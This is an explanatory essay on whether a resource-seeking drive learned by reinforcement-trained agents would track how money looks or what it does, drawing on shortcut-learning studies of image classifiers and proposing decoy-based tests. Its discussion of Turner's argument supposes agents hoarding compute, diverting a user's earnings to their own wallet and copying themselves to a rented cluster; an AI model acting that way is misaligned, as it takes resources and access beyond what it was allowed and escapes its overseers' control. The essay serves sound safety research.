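# Shortcut Learning as a Predictor of What a Learned Resource Drive Attaches To

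## What would it mean for a learned drive to attach to appearance?

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network solves a task by relying on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training examples. The network does well until it meets cases where the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. Researchers have documented this mostly in systems that label images or process text. People who work on AI safety worry about whether training could give agents, which are systems that take many actions in a row towards some result, a lasting tendency to gather money, computing power or access. Shortcut learning raises the question of whether such a tendency would attach to what money looked like in training or extend to anything that does what money does.

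A person's drive can attach to a resource's appearance or to its value. A coin collector and a miser would both pick up a gold sovereign from the pavement, but a bank transfer would add only to the miser's hoard.

### How reward changes a network

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. For an agent, the input to the calculation is whatever it currently observes (a screen, a page of text, a camera image) and the output is a probability for each action open to it. In reinforcement learning the agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions which scored well become more probable. In the simplest version, known as the policy gradient, the rule is:

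change in weights ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The weights move in this direction when R is above b, and in the opposite direction when R is below b.

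The formula has no term for why the action was good, and it does not require the agent to have any notion of reward, which is just a number in the training program. The update strengthens whatever inside the network made the action more probable. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) gives the example of an AI that picks up trash. If a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does some identifiable job, makes grabbing more probable when trash is near, and grabbing brings reward, then training gives that circuit more influence over what the AI does. The essay's general rule is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". A circuit aimed at something that reliably accompanies reward will gain influence, whether or not the developers intended it. Traits that no one rewards can rise in the same way, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*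 (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) measured in a small language model. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, training that favours reaching the goal favours reaching red objects exactly as much.

### Turner's argument and its weakest step

In 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied this picture to power. Turner argues that developers will train AI systems to finish tasks reliably and without supervision, because people will want that. Many tasks go better with more money, computing power or permissions, so the systems will often complete tasks by acquiring these things, and training will repeatedly strengthen the circuits that lead them to do so. Turner concludes that these circuits may favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit, describing this variously as "likely" and as "a decent chance".

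The argument's examples are ordinary, and none requires the agent to have a long-range plan. An agent reserves slightly more computing time than its experiments need, bargains so hard that it spoils a business relationship, or moves a little of the user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. In a more serious example, it rents a cluster and installs a copy of itself there in case something happens to the original, and justifies this in writing as a way to serve the user better.

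Turner had earlier worked on a different and better-known claim, that power is useful for a great many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. It showed that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend towards power. But a policy that is optimal for some goal gathers resources because they help with that goal, and there is no reason for it to continue once they stop helping. The 2024 argument is about gathering that continues after that point.

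The argument's weakest step is the last one, from rewarded actions to a lasting motive. The earlier steps are about behaviour. An agent that buys computing time to complete its task makes the same purchase and earns the same reward as one that values computing time for its own sake, and Turner accepts that rewarding the purchase could strengthen either motive.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how a means could become an end, using an AI that pursues reward only because reward serves a distant aim. If pursuing reward always serves that aim during training, the circuitry for holding back is never used and may disappear. The same could happen with money. Suppose the network contains a check for whether money is useful, and money is useful in every training case. The network could lose the check and score just as well. This makes a drive for money plausible,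 but it is an argument that training permits such a drive, not a measurement of whether training produces one.

One objection to this step is that many rival motives would fit the same training. The essay lists three broad families: a motive aimed at reward itself or something close to it, a long-range aim that makes the AI play along in training, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn high reward. A drive for resources would most naturally be one piece of the patchwork. In a new environment, though, the piece that fits may not exist yet, and training then strengthens some more general motive that does cope. The essay also grants that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a patchwork does perfectly well. Nobody can settle this by reasoning alone. Turner's argument is qualitative, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) observes that such arguments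 still dominate the discussion. The paper introduces a way of measuring the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning.

The difference between means and ends may also not matter in a machine. An agent that keeps some savings without being able to say what they are for is behaving sensibly, as people do when they buy insurance, and every agent must at some level stop deliberating and act. On this view, the "intrinsic" drive is just a good habit described in more alarming terms. Turner predicted that agents built within three years would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. Neither prediction does much to distinguish an intrinsic drive from a habit, since a flexible agent with useful habits would behave in both ways.

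A learned drive can be distinguished from precautionary saving when the resource is no longer useful and the agent has enough information to know that. The word *drive* is therefore best kept for a learned disposition to obtain something across many situations, including ones where obtaining it no longer serves the task. Precautionary saving is not a drive in this sense if it stops when the savings can no longer help.

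Ordinary choices will not reveal the difference, and an AI faces the same problem when it has to work out what a person wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) begins with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may eat vegetables as an end in itself, because she likes them better, or as a means to some further goal. The paper constructs a simple environment in which an assistant that mistakes such means for ends produces highly undesirable outcomes. Because the assistant is wrong about a human's goals rather than its own, the result does not show that agents turn their own means into ends.

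### Appearance, role and attachment

Even if the weak step holds and training produces a drive, Turner's argument leaves open what the drive would be toward. "Power" is an observer's word for what the rewarded episodes had in common. The network itself dealt with particular things such as coins, account balances, passwords, and rented machines.

A *resource* is anything that lets an agent do more if the agent possesses it. Its *appearance* is the properties the agent can read directly from its input, such as a colour, a shape or a word. For an agent that works in text, the letters "USD" are appearance, just as yellowness is for a robot with a camera. A resource's *role* is what it lets its holder do, such as exchange it for other things. An agent cannot read the role directly from the object, so it has to learn it by using the object, watching what happens to others who use it, or reading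 about it. A drive *attaches* to whichever property of the rewarded things it responds to.

Research on shortcut learning gives a reason to expect a learned drive to attach to appearance. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

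At least three rules would have solved that training set: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on new pictures of the same kind, so distinguishing them requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, which researchers call *out of distribution*. Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. The best-known example is an image classifier that relies on an object's texture and largely ignores its shape.

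Geirhos and colleagues admit that the right rule depends on who is judging. Everybody agrees that shape is the right rule for telling stars from moons, but the right rule is less clear for a drive. Developers who reward an agent for finishing tasks intended no drive at all, so neither an attachment to the look of money nor an attachment to its use is the "intended solution". An attachment to the look of money can therefore be called a shortcut only by analogy.

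Agents that work for reward may also learn shortcuts, as a story repeated by Geirhos and colleagues suggests. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish very similar colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. A colleague told one of the paper's authors this story in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019, so it is an illustration and hardly evidence. Still, the rats were acting in a maze rather than labelling pictures, which makes their case somewhat closer to that of an agent.

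### The prediction

Suppose an agent trains for years in a simulated town, where it earns reward for finishing errands. Most errands require buying something, and the only money in town is the gold coin, so the agent gathers gold coins on nearly every errand. Suppose also that training leaves it with a drive, so that it now picks up coins even when it has no errand to run and nothing to buy.

In training, an object could buy things if and only if it looked like a gold coin, so reward could not have favored a drive toward one property over a drive toward the other. To find out which property the drive responds to, a tester has to vary the two independently, which gives four combinations.

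| | It buys things | It does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar look** | *The gold coin.* Either kind of drive: the agent gathers it. | *A decoy: a gold disc that every shop refuses.* Appearance-bound drive: the agent gathers it. Role-bound drive: the agent leaves it. |
| **New look** | *A new currency: blue paper slips that every shop accepts.* Appearance-bound drive: the agent leaves it. Role-bound drive: the agent gathers it. | *A grey pebble.* Either kind of drive: the agent leaves it. |

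Training covered only the top left and the bottom right. The decoy and the new currency are *cue conflicts*, tests in which two features that agreed in training indicate different answers. If the shortcut findings also apply to drives, the agent will probably ignore the blue slips and go after the worthless discs. Nobody appears to have tested this on an agent with a trained resource drive, so the prediction is an inference from other kinds of system.

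The test is informative only if the agent has had the chance to learn what the new objects do. An agent that has never seen a shop accept a blue slip will ignore it regardless of what its drive is attached to, and one that has never seen a shop refuse a gold disc may collect discs because it mistakenly thinks they have value. The tester also has to remove any task that requires money, because the agent may otherwise gather blue slips just to complete the task, which would reveal nothing about a drive. The gold disc decoy is less vulnerable to this second problem, since no task gives an informed agent a reason to want it. Similar behavior has already appeared in games, where some trained agents collect more keys than there are chests to open.

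The drive may also attach partly to appearance and partly to role. Let p(x) be the share of occasions on which the agent picks up object x when no errand calls for it and doing so takes a little extra time. A drive attached only to appearance would put p(disc) close to p(coin) and p(slip) close to p(pebble). A drive attached only to role would put p(slip) close to p(coin) and p(disc) close to p(pebble). If both properties count, p(disc) and p(slip) will both be above p(pebble), and their sizes give a rough idea of how much each property contributes.

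Training could also fill in the missing combinations. In an earlier thought experiment about getting an AI to value diamonds, Turner worried that it would learn to approach gems, shiny objects, or objects in general. The suggested remedy was to place decoys in its path, such as sapphires and shiny white non-diamonds, and penalise it for approaching them. The imaginary town had no decoys, and an ordinary training environment will contain few unless somebody adds them.

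The answer matters because testers see an agent's behaviour before its release and have to guess at its behaviour afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motive behind it. It also warns that the selection model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. Reflection may therefore change an attachment found in testing.

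While the difference between role-bound and appearance-bound drives lasts, testers can use it to predict in which direction their results will mislead them. Suppose an agent hoards dollars in a simulated company. If the drive is role-bound, it will extend further in use than the test showed, to credits, permissions and kinds of asset that did not exist when the testers designed the simulation. If it is appearance-bound, it will extend less far, and the agent will gather a new asset only when some task gives it a reason to. Testers who fill their simulation with invented tokens, so that the agent cannot fall back on anything familiar, would miss an appearance-bound drive for dollars. It would first show up when the agent got access to a real bank account.

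## What have the texture, shape and spurious-correlation experiments found?

The prediction that a drive for money would follow the look of money rests on experiments with image classifiers, especially one that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Many researchers used to believe that networks recognise objects by building up shapes, combining edges into wheels and windows, and these into a car. The experiment tested this belief against a rival idea, that networks rely mainly on surface texture. It used convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CNNs pass small filters across an image and were then the standard design for vision.

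### The cue-conflict experiment

The networks did poorly on silhouettes and line drawings, which lack texture, but perhaps only because their training had included no such pictures. To test whether the networks relied on texture, the researchers needed pictures with natural-looking surfaces in which shape and texture matched different objects.

They started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, spread over 16 categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks under test already labelled correctly. Then they used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 hybrids, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, under instructions that favoured neither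 cue. The networks labelled the same pictures. The score was:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score excludes answers that match neither cue. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, and VGG-16 17.2%. Most of the later studies also use ResNet-50.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer carried any information about the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 that could only take in patches nine pixels wide. The right label was among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs and 10% of repainted ones. Tiny patches of surface are enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn more. Geirhos and colleagues concluded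 that the texture bias came from the ImageNet data rather than from the design of the networks.

### The pneumonia classifier

Networks rely on features outside an object as well as on its texture. In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. The best-measured example comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on new scans from those two and from a third, in Indiana. The three collections totalled 158,323 scans.

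The measure was AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH scans reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Oddly, it did better on the two systems' scans combined than on either system's alone, where it reached 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

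The difference in pneumonia rates explains this. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of NIH scans. On a mixture of the two, someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would score 0.861. This method gives no advantage within a single hospital system.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of scans from the two training systems. Retellings often mention a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The network did respond to the token, but it could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

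To find out whether pneumonia networks used this information about the hospital, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it had trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. With almost all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. With almost all of them at the NIH, it scored 0.849 and 0.683. The feature's *predictivity*, meaning how reliably it goes with the right answer, was therefore enough to make the hospital a shortcut, whichever hospital had most of the cases.

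The Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the outside scores are imprecise, and the researchers could not trace every difference between the hospitals. Networks did significantly worse on outside scans in only three of the five main comparisons. But the experiment with the split cases is strong evidence, because it changed the correlation and kept the hospitals and the type of network the same. It also shows that an ordinary test can mislead, since the networks that relied most on the shortcut had the best scores on scans from familiar hospitals.

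### Why ImageNet favoured texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether CNNs learn texture more readily than shape. They trained networks from the start on images in which the two conflict, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, in which a large letter (the shape) is made of small copies of another letter (the texture). Because both cues are letters, only their size could make one harder to read than the other. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it with less data and less training than the small ones.

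The cause therefore had to lie mostly in ordinary training, and Hermann and colleagues traced part of it to random cropping. Engineers usually add variety by training the network on random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8% of its area. A small crop of a dog shows plenty of fur but no outline. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a second series of experiments, the researchers kept the random crops but distorted the colours and added blur and noise, which brought shape bias to 36.1%. Also requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%, and stronger distortion with longer training raised it to 62.2%. None of these changes involved paintings or altered the network's design.

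With the shift, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Texture helps with classifying ImageNet photographs, which include many dog breeds with similar outlines. It counts as a shortcut only if the network is also meant to recognize sketches.

Hermann and colleagues could also extract more shape information from the networks' later layers than the networks' answers reflected. This means a network can represent a feature without using it. An agent with a drive for gold coins might likewise represent accurately what money is for and still have a drive that responds to the gold.

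### The dispute over how to measure it

The cue-conflict test became the standard, but critics later found problems with it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list several. The "texture" in the hybrid images includes colour and pieces of outline, and it also covers the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. More basically, the test measures which cue determines the network's answer when two cues disagree, and the network may rely on a different cue in normal photographs.

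They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each of 800 photographs into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall outline but leaves the parts recognisable. Shuffling a six-by-six grid also destroys the parts, which they call local shape. A smoothing filter removed most of the fine texture, and conversion to grey removed the colour. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without the overall outline, 80% without texture and 92% without colour, but only 28% without local shape. Twenty human participants kept 76% of their accuracy without local shape, as did CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% in the same condition.

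Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely on local shape. The difficulty is that shuffling 36 tiles may simply do more damage than a smoothing filter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, set out to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, chosen independently of the networks under test, and computed how well these separated the 16 categories:

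J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

A damage of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. The researchers then blurred the pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, both at varying strengths, and compared conditions with similar damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, so texture again came out as the more important cue, contrary to Burgert's conclusion.

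The reversal is not decisive. Jiang and colleagues changed the image operations as well as the scale, replacing the smoothing filter with a Gaussian blur and the shuffled tiles with warping. Burgert and colleagues had found that Gaussian blur removes more shape information than the filter they chose. At a representative setting in the new study, blur lowered one measure of shape to 57% of its original value, so some of the accuracy that the CNNs lost under blur may be due to lost shape. The gap was also modest. At that setting, the CNNs kept an average of 68.3% of their accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping, and one of the five, EfficientNet, kept more under blur. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models and pictures they tested.

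*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how recognisable the shapes and textures in the hybrids are. With all of ImageNet's labels available, the networks gave the correct shape label for 4% of the hybrids on average and the correct texture label for 21%. The shape-bias score doesn't reflect this low accuracy, because it divides the number of correct shape labels by the total number of correct shape and texture labels. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

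People also struggled to identify the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name the shapes and textures, then measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the hybrids, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture. Part of the human preference for shape may therefore come from textures that people could not make out. An earlier control by Geirhos and colleagues is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. People who were told to ignore shape and go by texture still had a shape bias of around 70%.

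Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that uses 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape (such as an hourglass) and half by texture (such as a strawberry), with each cue shown in as pure a form as possible. The score for each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right label in the network's list of guesses, so a right label in second place scores 0.5 and one in hundredth place scores 0.01. Human agreement on these pictures was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

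ResNet-50 went through all four tests, with four different outcomes:

| Study | Test | Result for ResNet-50 | Main cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Hybrids of two categories | Shape bias of 22% | Texture |
| Burgert and colleagues | One feature weakened at a time | Keeps 80% of accuracy without texture, 28% without local shape | Local shape |
| Kim and colleagues | Pure shape and pure texture | Texture has 0.49 of the combined score | Neither |
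| Jiang and colleagues | Blur and warping (one setting) | Keeps 64% under blur, 72% under warping | Texture, by less |

Some of these results are compatible, since ResNet-50 could recognise pure shapes and pure textures about equally well and still follow the texture when the two conflict in one image. But Burgert and Jiang both tried to measure reliance, and they disagree. Any claim about which cue an ordinary CNN relies on more currently needs to specify how reliance was measured.

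Jiang's objection has less force against another of Burgert's findings, because the comparison keeps the operation the same and changes the data. The researchers trained the same design, ResNet-50, on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, with five datasets of each, and applied the same operations to all of them. Which features a network relied on depended on which ones carried the information in its data. Networks for everyday photographs suffered most from losing local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture, as one would expect when the categories are things like fields and residential areas.

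### Large models

Most of this evidence comes from types of CNN that are no longer state of the art. Vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, tend to rely less on texture, and larger models seem to rely on it even less. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported that their model's balance of shape and texture was closer to that of people than any earlier model's.

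*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) is the largest cue-conflict study of models that combine vision and language. It showed the original hybrids to a range of these models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and asked each to pick the best description from a list. Their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans. Most had a stronger shape bias than CLIP, which many of them use as their visual component and which scores about 60%.

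The preference also changed with the wording of the question, so it is hardly a fixed property of the network. Gavrikov and colleagues shifted the shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy, by asking for the shape or the texture and by having another language model search for more effective prompts. The visual component evidently passed on both cues, and the language component relied almost entirely on one of them. In one model that they examined closely, the shape and texture answers were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases.

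Learning from language may be part of the reason these models lean towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of ordinary vision networks moved them markedly from texture towards shape, though the test used a small set of images in which the two conflict. How a model learns also matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that learn to generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional CNNs do. It also found that the balance varies a great deal between kinds of object, so a single percentage for a whole model leaves out much of this variation.

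*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) reports more pessimistic results from testing 26 vision-language models on pure silhouettes, including those of 1,160 creatures from the Pokémon games. GPT-4.1 named 79% of the Pokémon from colour pictures and 49% from silhouettes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65% to 53%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%. Baranwal and colleagues take the drops as evidence of a general dependence on texture.

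Silhouettes can't establish that much, because they remove colour and all the lines inside the outline along with the texture. They are also an unfamiliar type of picture, which is the problem that led to the hybrids. Baranwal and colleagues add that shrinking the pictures to 200 pixels may have caused some of the errors. The drop in accuracy also varied widely between sets of objects. Across 16 openly available models, average accuracy fell from 41% to 6% on one set of everyday objects, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a set of thin objects, which are easy to recognise from their outlines. The newest of these models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a cue-conflict score for the leading models of late 2026.

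### Forecasting from these results

Across these studies, networks have relied on texture, pieces of outline, colour, grass, the identity of a hospital and, in the stars and moons example, position in the picture. Each feature correlated with the right answer in the training data, and the network could extract it. The features have little else in common. Only some network designs could use the position shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have done so.

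By analogy with these picture-labelling networks, if the look of money and its use always coincide in training, a drive may well attach to some part of the look. The experiments do not support a more specific forecast, such as that the drive will attach to the colour of the coins and ignore their shape because networks rely on surface features. Predicting which feature it will be requires knowing what went with reward in that particular training environment, just as predicting which features a classifier will use requires knowing whether it learned from satellite images or holiday photographs.

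The feature may also be one that no person would think of. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate scans from two departments of Mount Sinai without error. They later discovered that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that one of the machines stored its images with black and white reversed. In a simulated company, the counterpart of gold might be the dollar sign, but it could equally be the position of a number on the screen or the phrasing of a payment notice. In the latter cases, the agent might ignore a decoy that copies only the dollar sign, and the testers would wrongly conclude that its drive does not depend on appearance.

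The dispute over measurement also matters for these tests, because a ratio can hide how much an agent collects. Suppose one agent picks up 8% of the worthless gold discs and 2% of the valid blue slips, and another picks up 80% and 20%. Both favour appearance by four to one, but the first collects very little of either. Testers should report both rates, and should first check that the agent can recognise the disc as a coin.

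## Why does a network rely on one feature rather than another?

Gold coins are the only money in the imaginary town, so correlation with reward cannot determine whether a drive attaches to their look or to their use. Experiments on classifiers suggest that which feature a network relies on also depends on how easily it can extract each one from its input. When two features are equally reliable, this difference can determine which one the network uses, and it can even lead the network to rely on the less reliable one.

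### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which they could set a feature's predictivity separately from its *availability*, their term for how easily a network can extract it.

Each example has a category y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the potential shortcut. The researchers drew each number from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on μ when y is +1 and on −μ when y is −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number has the same sign as y. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

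The network never receives the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c are amplifications. Raising α_s gives the shortcut a larger share of the input without changing how predictive it is. The researchers could also make a feature harder to extract by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions, which the network would then have to undo.

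After training, they tested the network on a grid of 900 points that covered all combinations of the two features, including those where the features indicate different categories. A network's agreement with a feature is the share of points where its answer matches the feature's sign, minus the share where it does not. The score was:

reliance = |agreement with z_s| − |agreement with z_c|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

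A network that follows only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1. The second line is included because even an ideal classifier partly uses the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the researchers' chosen correlation between the features, that classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight.

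Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. Networks relied on the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with more layers, while linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums, showed little of it.

A mathematical analysis in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger α · μ. Such a network is therefore more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature at 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times as great. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the core feature's amplification. The proof assumes a very wide network and data with little noise, so these thresholds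 illustrate the trade-off but won't hold exactly in a real network.

The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and used size to control availability. The network relied on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They also tested Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. None of these changes affected how well the background predicted the bird, so the results are good evidence that availability matters separately from predictivity.

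Availability is harder to measure outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimated it mathematically from the network and its training data, and got higher values when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. Such an estimate therefore partly reflects predictivity. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no shared formal definition of a shortcut feature.

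An easier way to predict which feature a network will rely on is to examine the network before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which two features always coincided. After training, a simple classifier could read colour from the network's internal activity more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The order was the same in the untrained network. Texture came last even though ImageNet networks are known for relying on it, so a feature's availability evidently depends on the particular images.

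*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for large language models that misbehave broadly after extra training on a narrow task. The models' internal activity on a test question before that training predicted how well they would behave on it afterwards. In an agent built on a language model, the first candidate for a drive to attach to would be whatever the model represented most clearly about money before any reward.

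### Why the second feature stays unlearned

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories with that feature. In one experiment, a simple feature could predict the category 95% of the time, and many complex features could each predict it every time. Networks relied exclusively on the simple feature and got about 95% accuracy on new examples, although they learned the complex features and reached 100% when the simple one was removed.

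The same networks got up to 99.9% of their training examples right, apparently by memorising the exceptions rather than learning the better rule. If drives behave the same way, an occasional counterfeit in the town of gold coins may not be enough to shift an attachment from how the coins look to what they can be used for.

The main explanation is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory. In ordinary classifier training, every update is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Once one feature has brought p close to 1, the updates are too small to strengthen other features much.

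A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a classifier has to tell money from everything else using two inputs. The "look" input is +3 for money and −3 for other things, and the "role" input is +1 for money and −1 for other things. Both are perfectly predictive, but look is three times as strong. The classifier computes:

score = w_look · look + w_role · role

p(money) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

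Both weights start at 0. For a piece of money, training raises each weight at a rate of (1 − p) times its input, and the other examples have the same effect by symmetry. The table compares a classifier that has only the role input with one that has both inputs.

| Training time | Error, role only | w_role, role only | Error, both inputs | w_role, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.22 |
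| 10 | 10% | 2.18 | 1.0% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.57 | 0.1% | 0.69 |

With both inputs, the error falls to 1% in a tenth of the time, and the weight on role almost stops growing. At time 100, the classifier gives a blue paper slip that every shop accepts (look −3, role +1) a 0.4% chance of being money, because its weight on role, though positive, is far too small to outweigh the look.

Here both features predict the label perfectly. If the look sometimes predicted the wrong label, some error would remain, and a classifier this simple would eventually learn sensible weights for the two inputs. That fits the finding that linear networks show little shortcut bias. A larger network can memorise the exceptions, as the networks of Shah and colleagues apparently did, so the error disappears anyway.

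Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network when two features of unequal strength interact during learning. They also shifted points on a plane slightly so that one coordinate was just enough to separate the categories. A network with 500 hidden units then did not use the other coordinate, even with longer training or several standard remedies. Penalising large output scores helped because it stops p from getting so close to 1.

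The theorem concerns classifiers, but the policy gradient contains a similar factor. When a network uses a softmax to convert scores into action probabilities, the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to the chosen action's score is 1 − π(a | s). An agent that already picks up gold coins nearly every time therefore gets almost no further update from doing so, even if it has learned little about what coins are for. This makes gradient starvation plausible in a resource drive, though that is an inference from the formula.

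Language models offer a partial test. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) compares how models learn the punctuation of code with how they learn which earlier line defined a variable. In a small model, updates for the variable names stayed weak while the model learned the punctuation, then surged. Blocking the updates from punctuation made the model learn the variables sooner. In Pythia-160M, a public language model with saved copies from throughout its training, updates barely aligned with variable tracking at first, and the alignment rose steadily only from about step 20,000 of 143,000.

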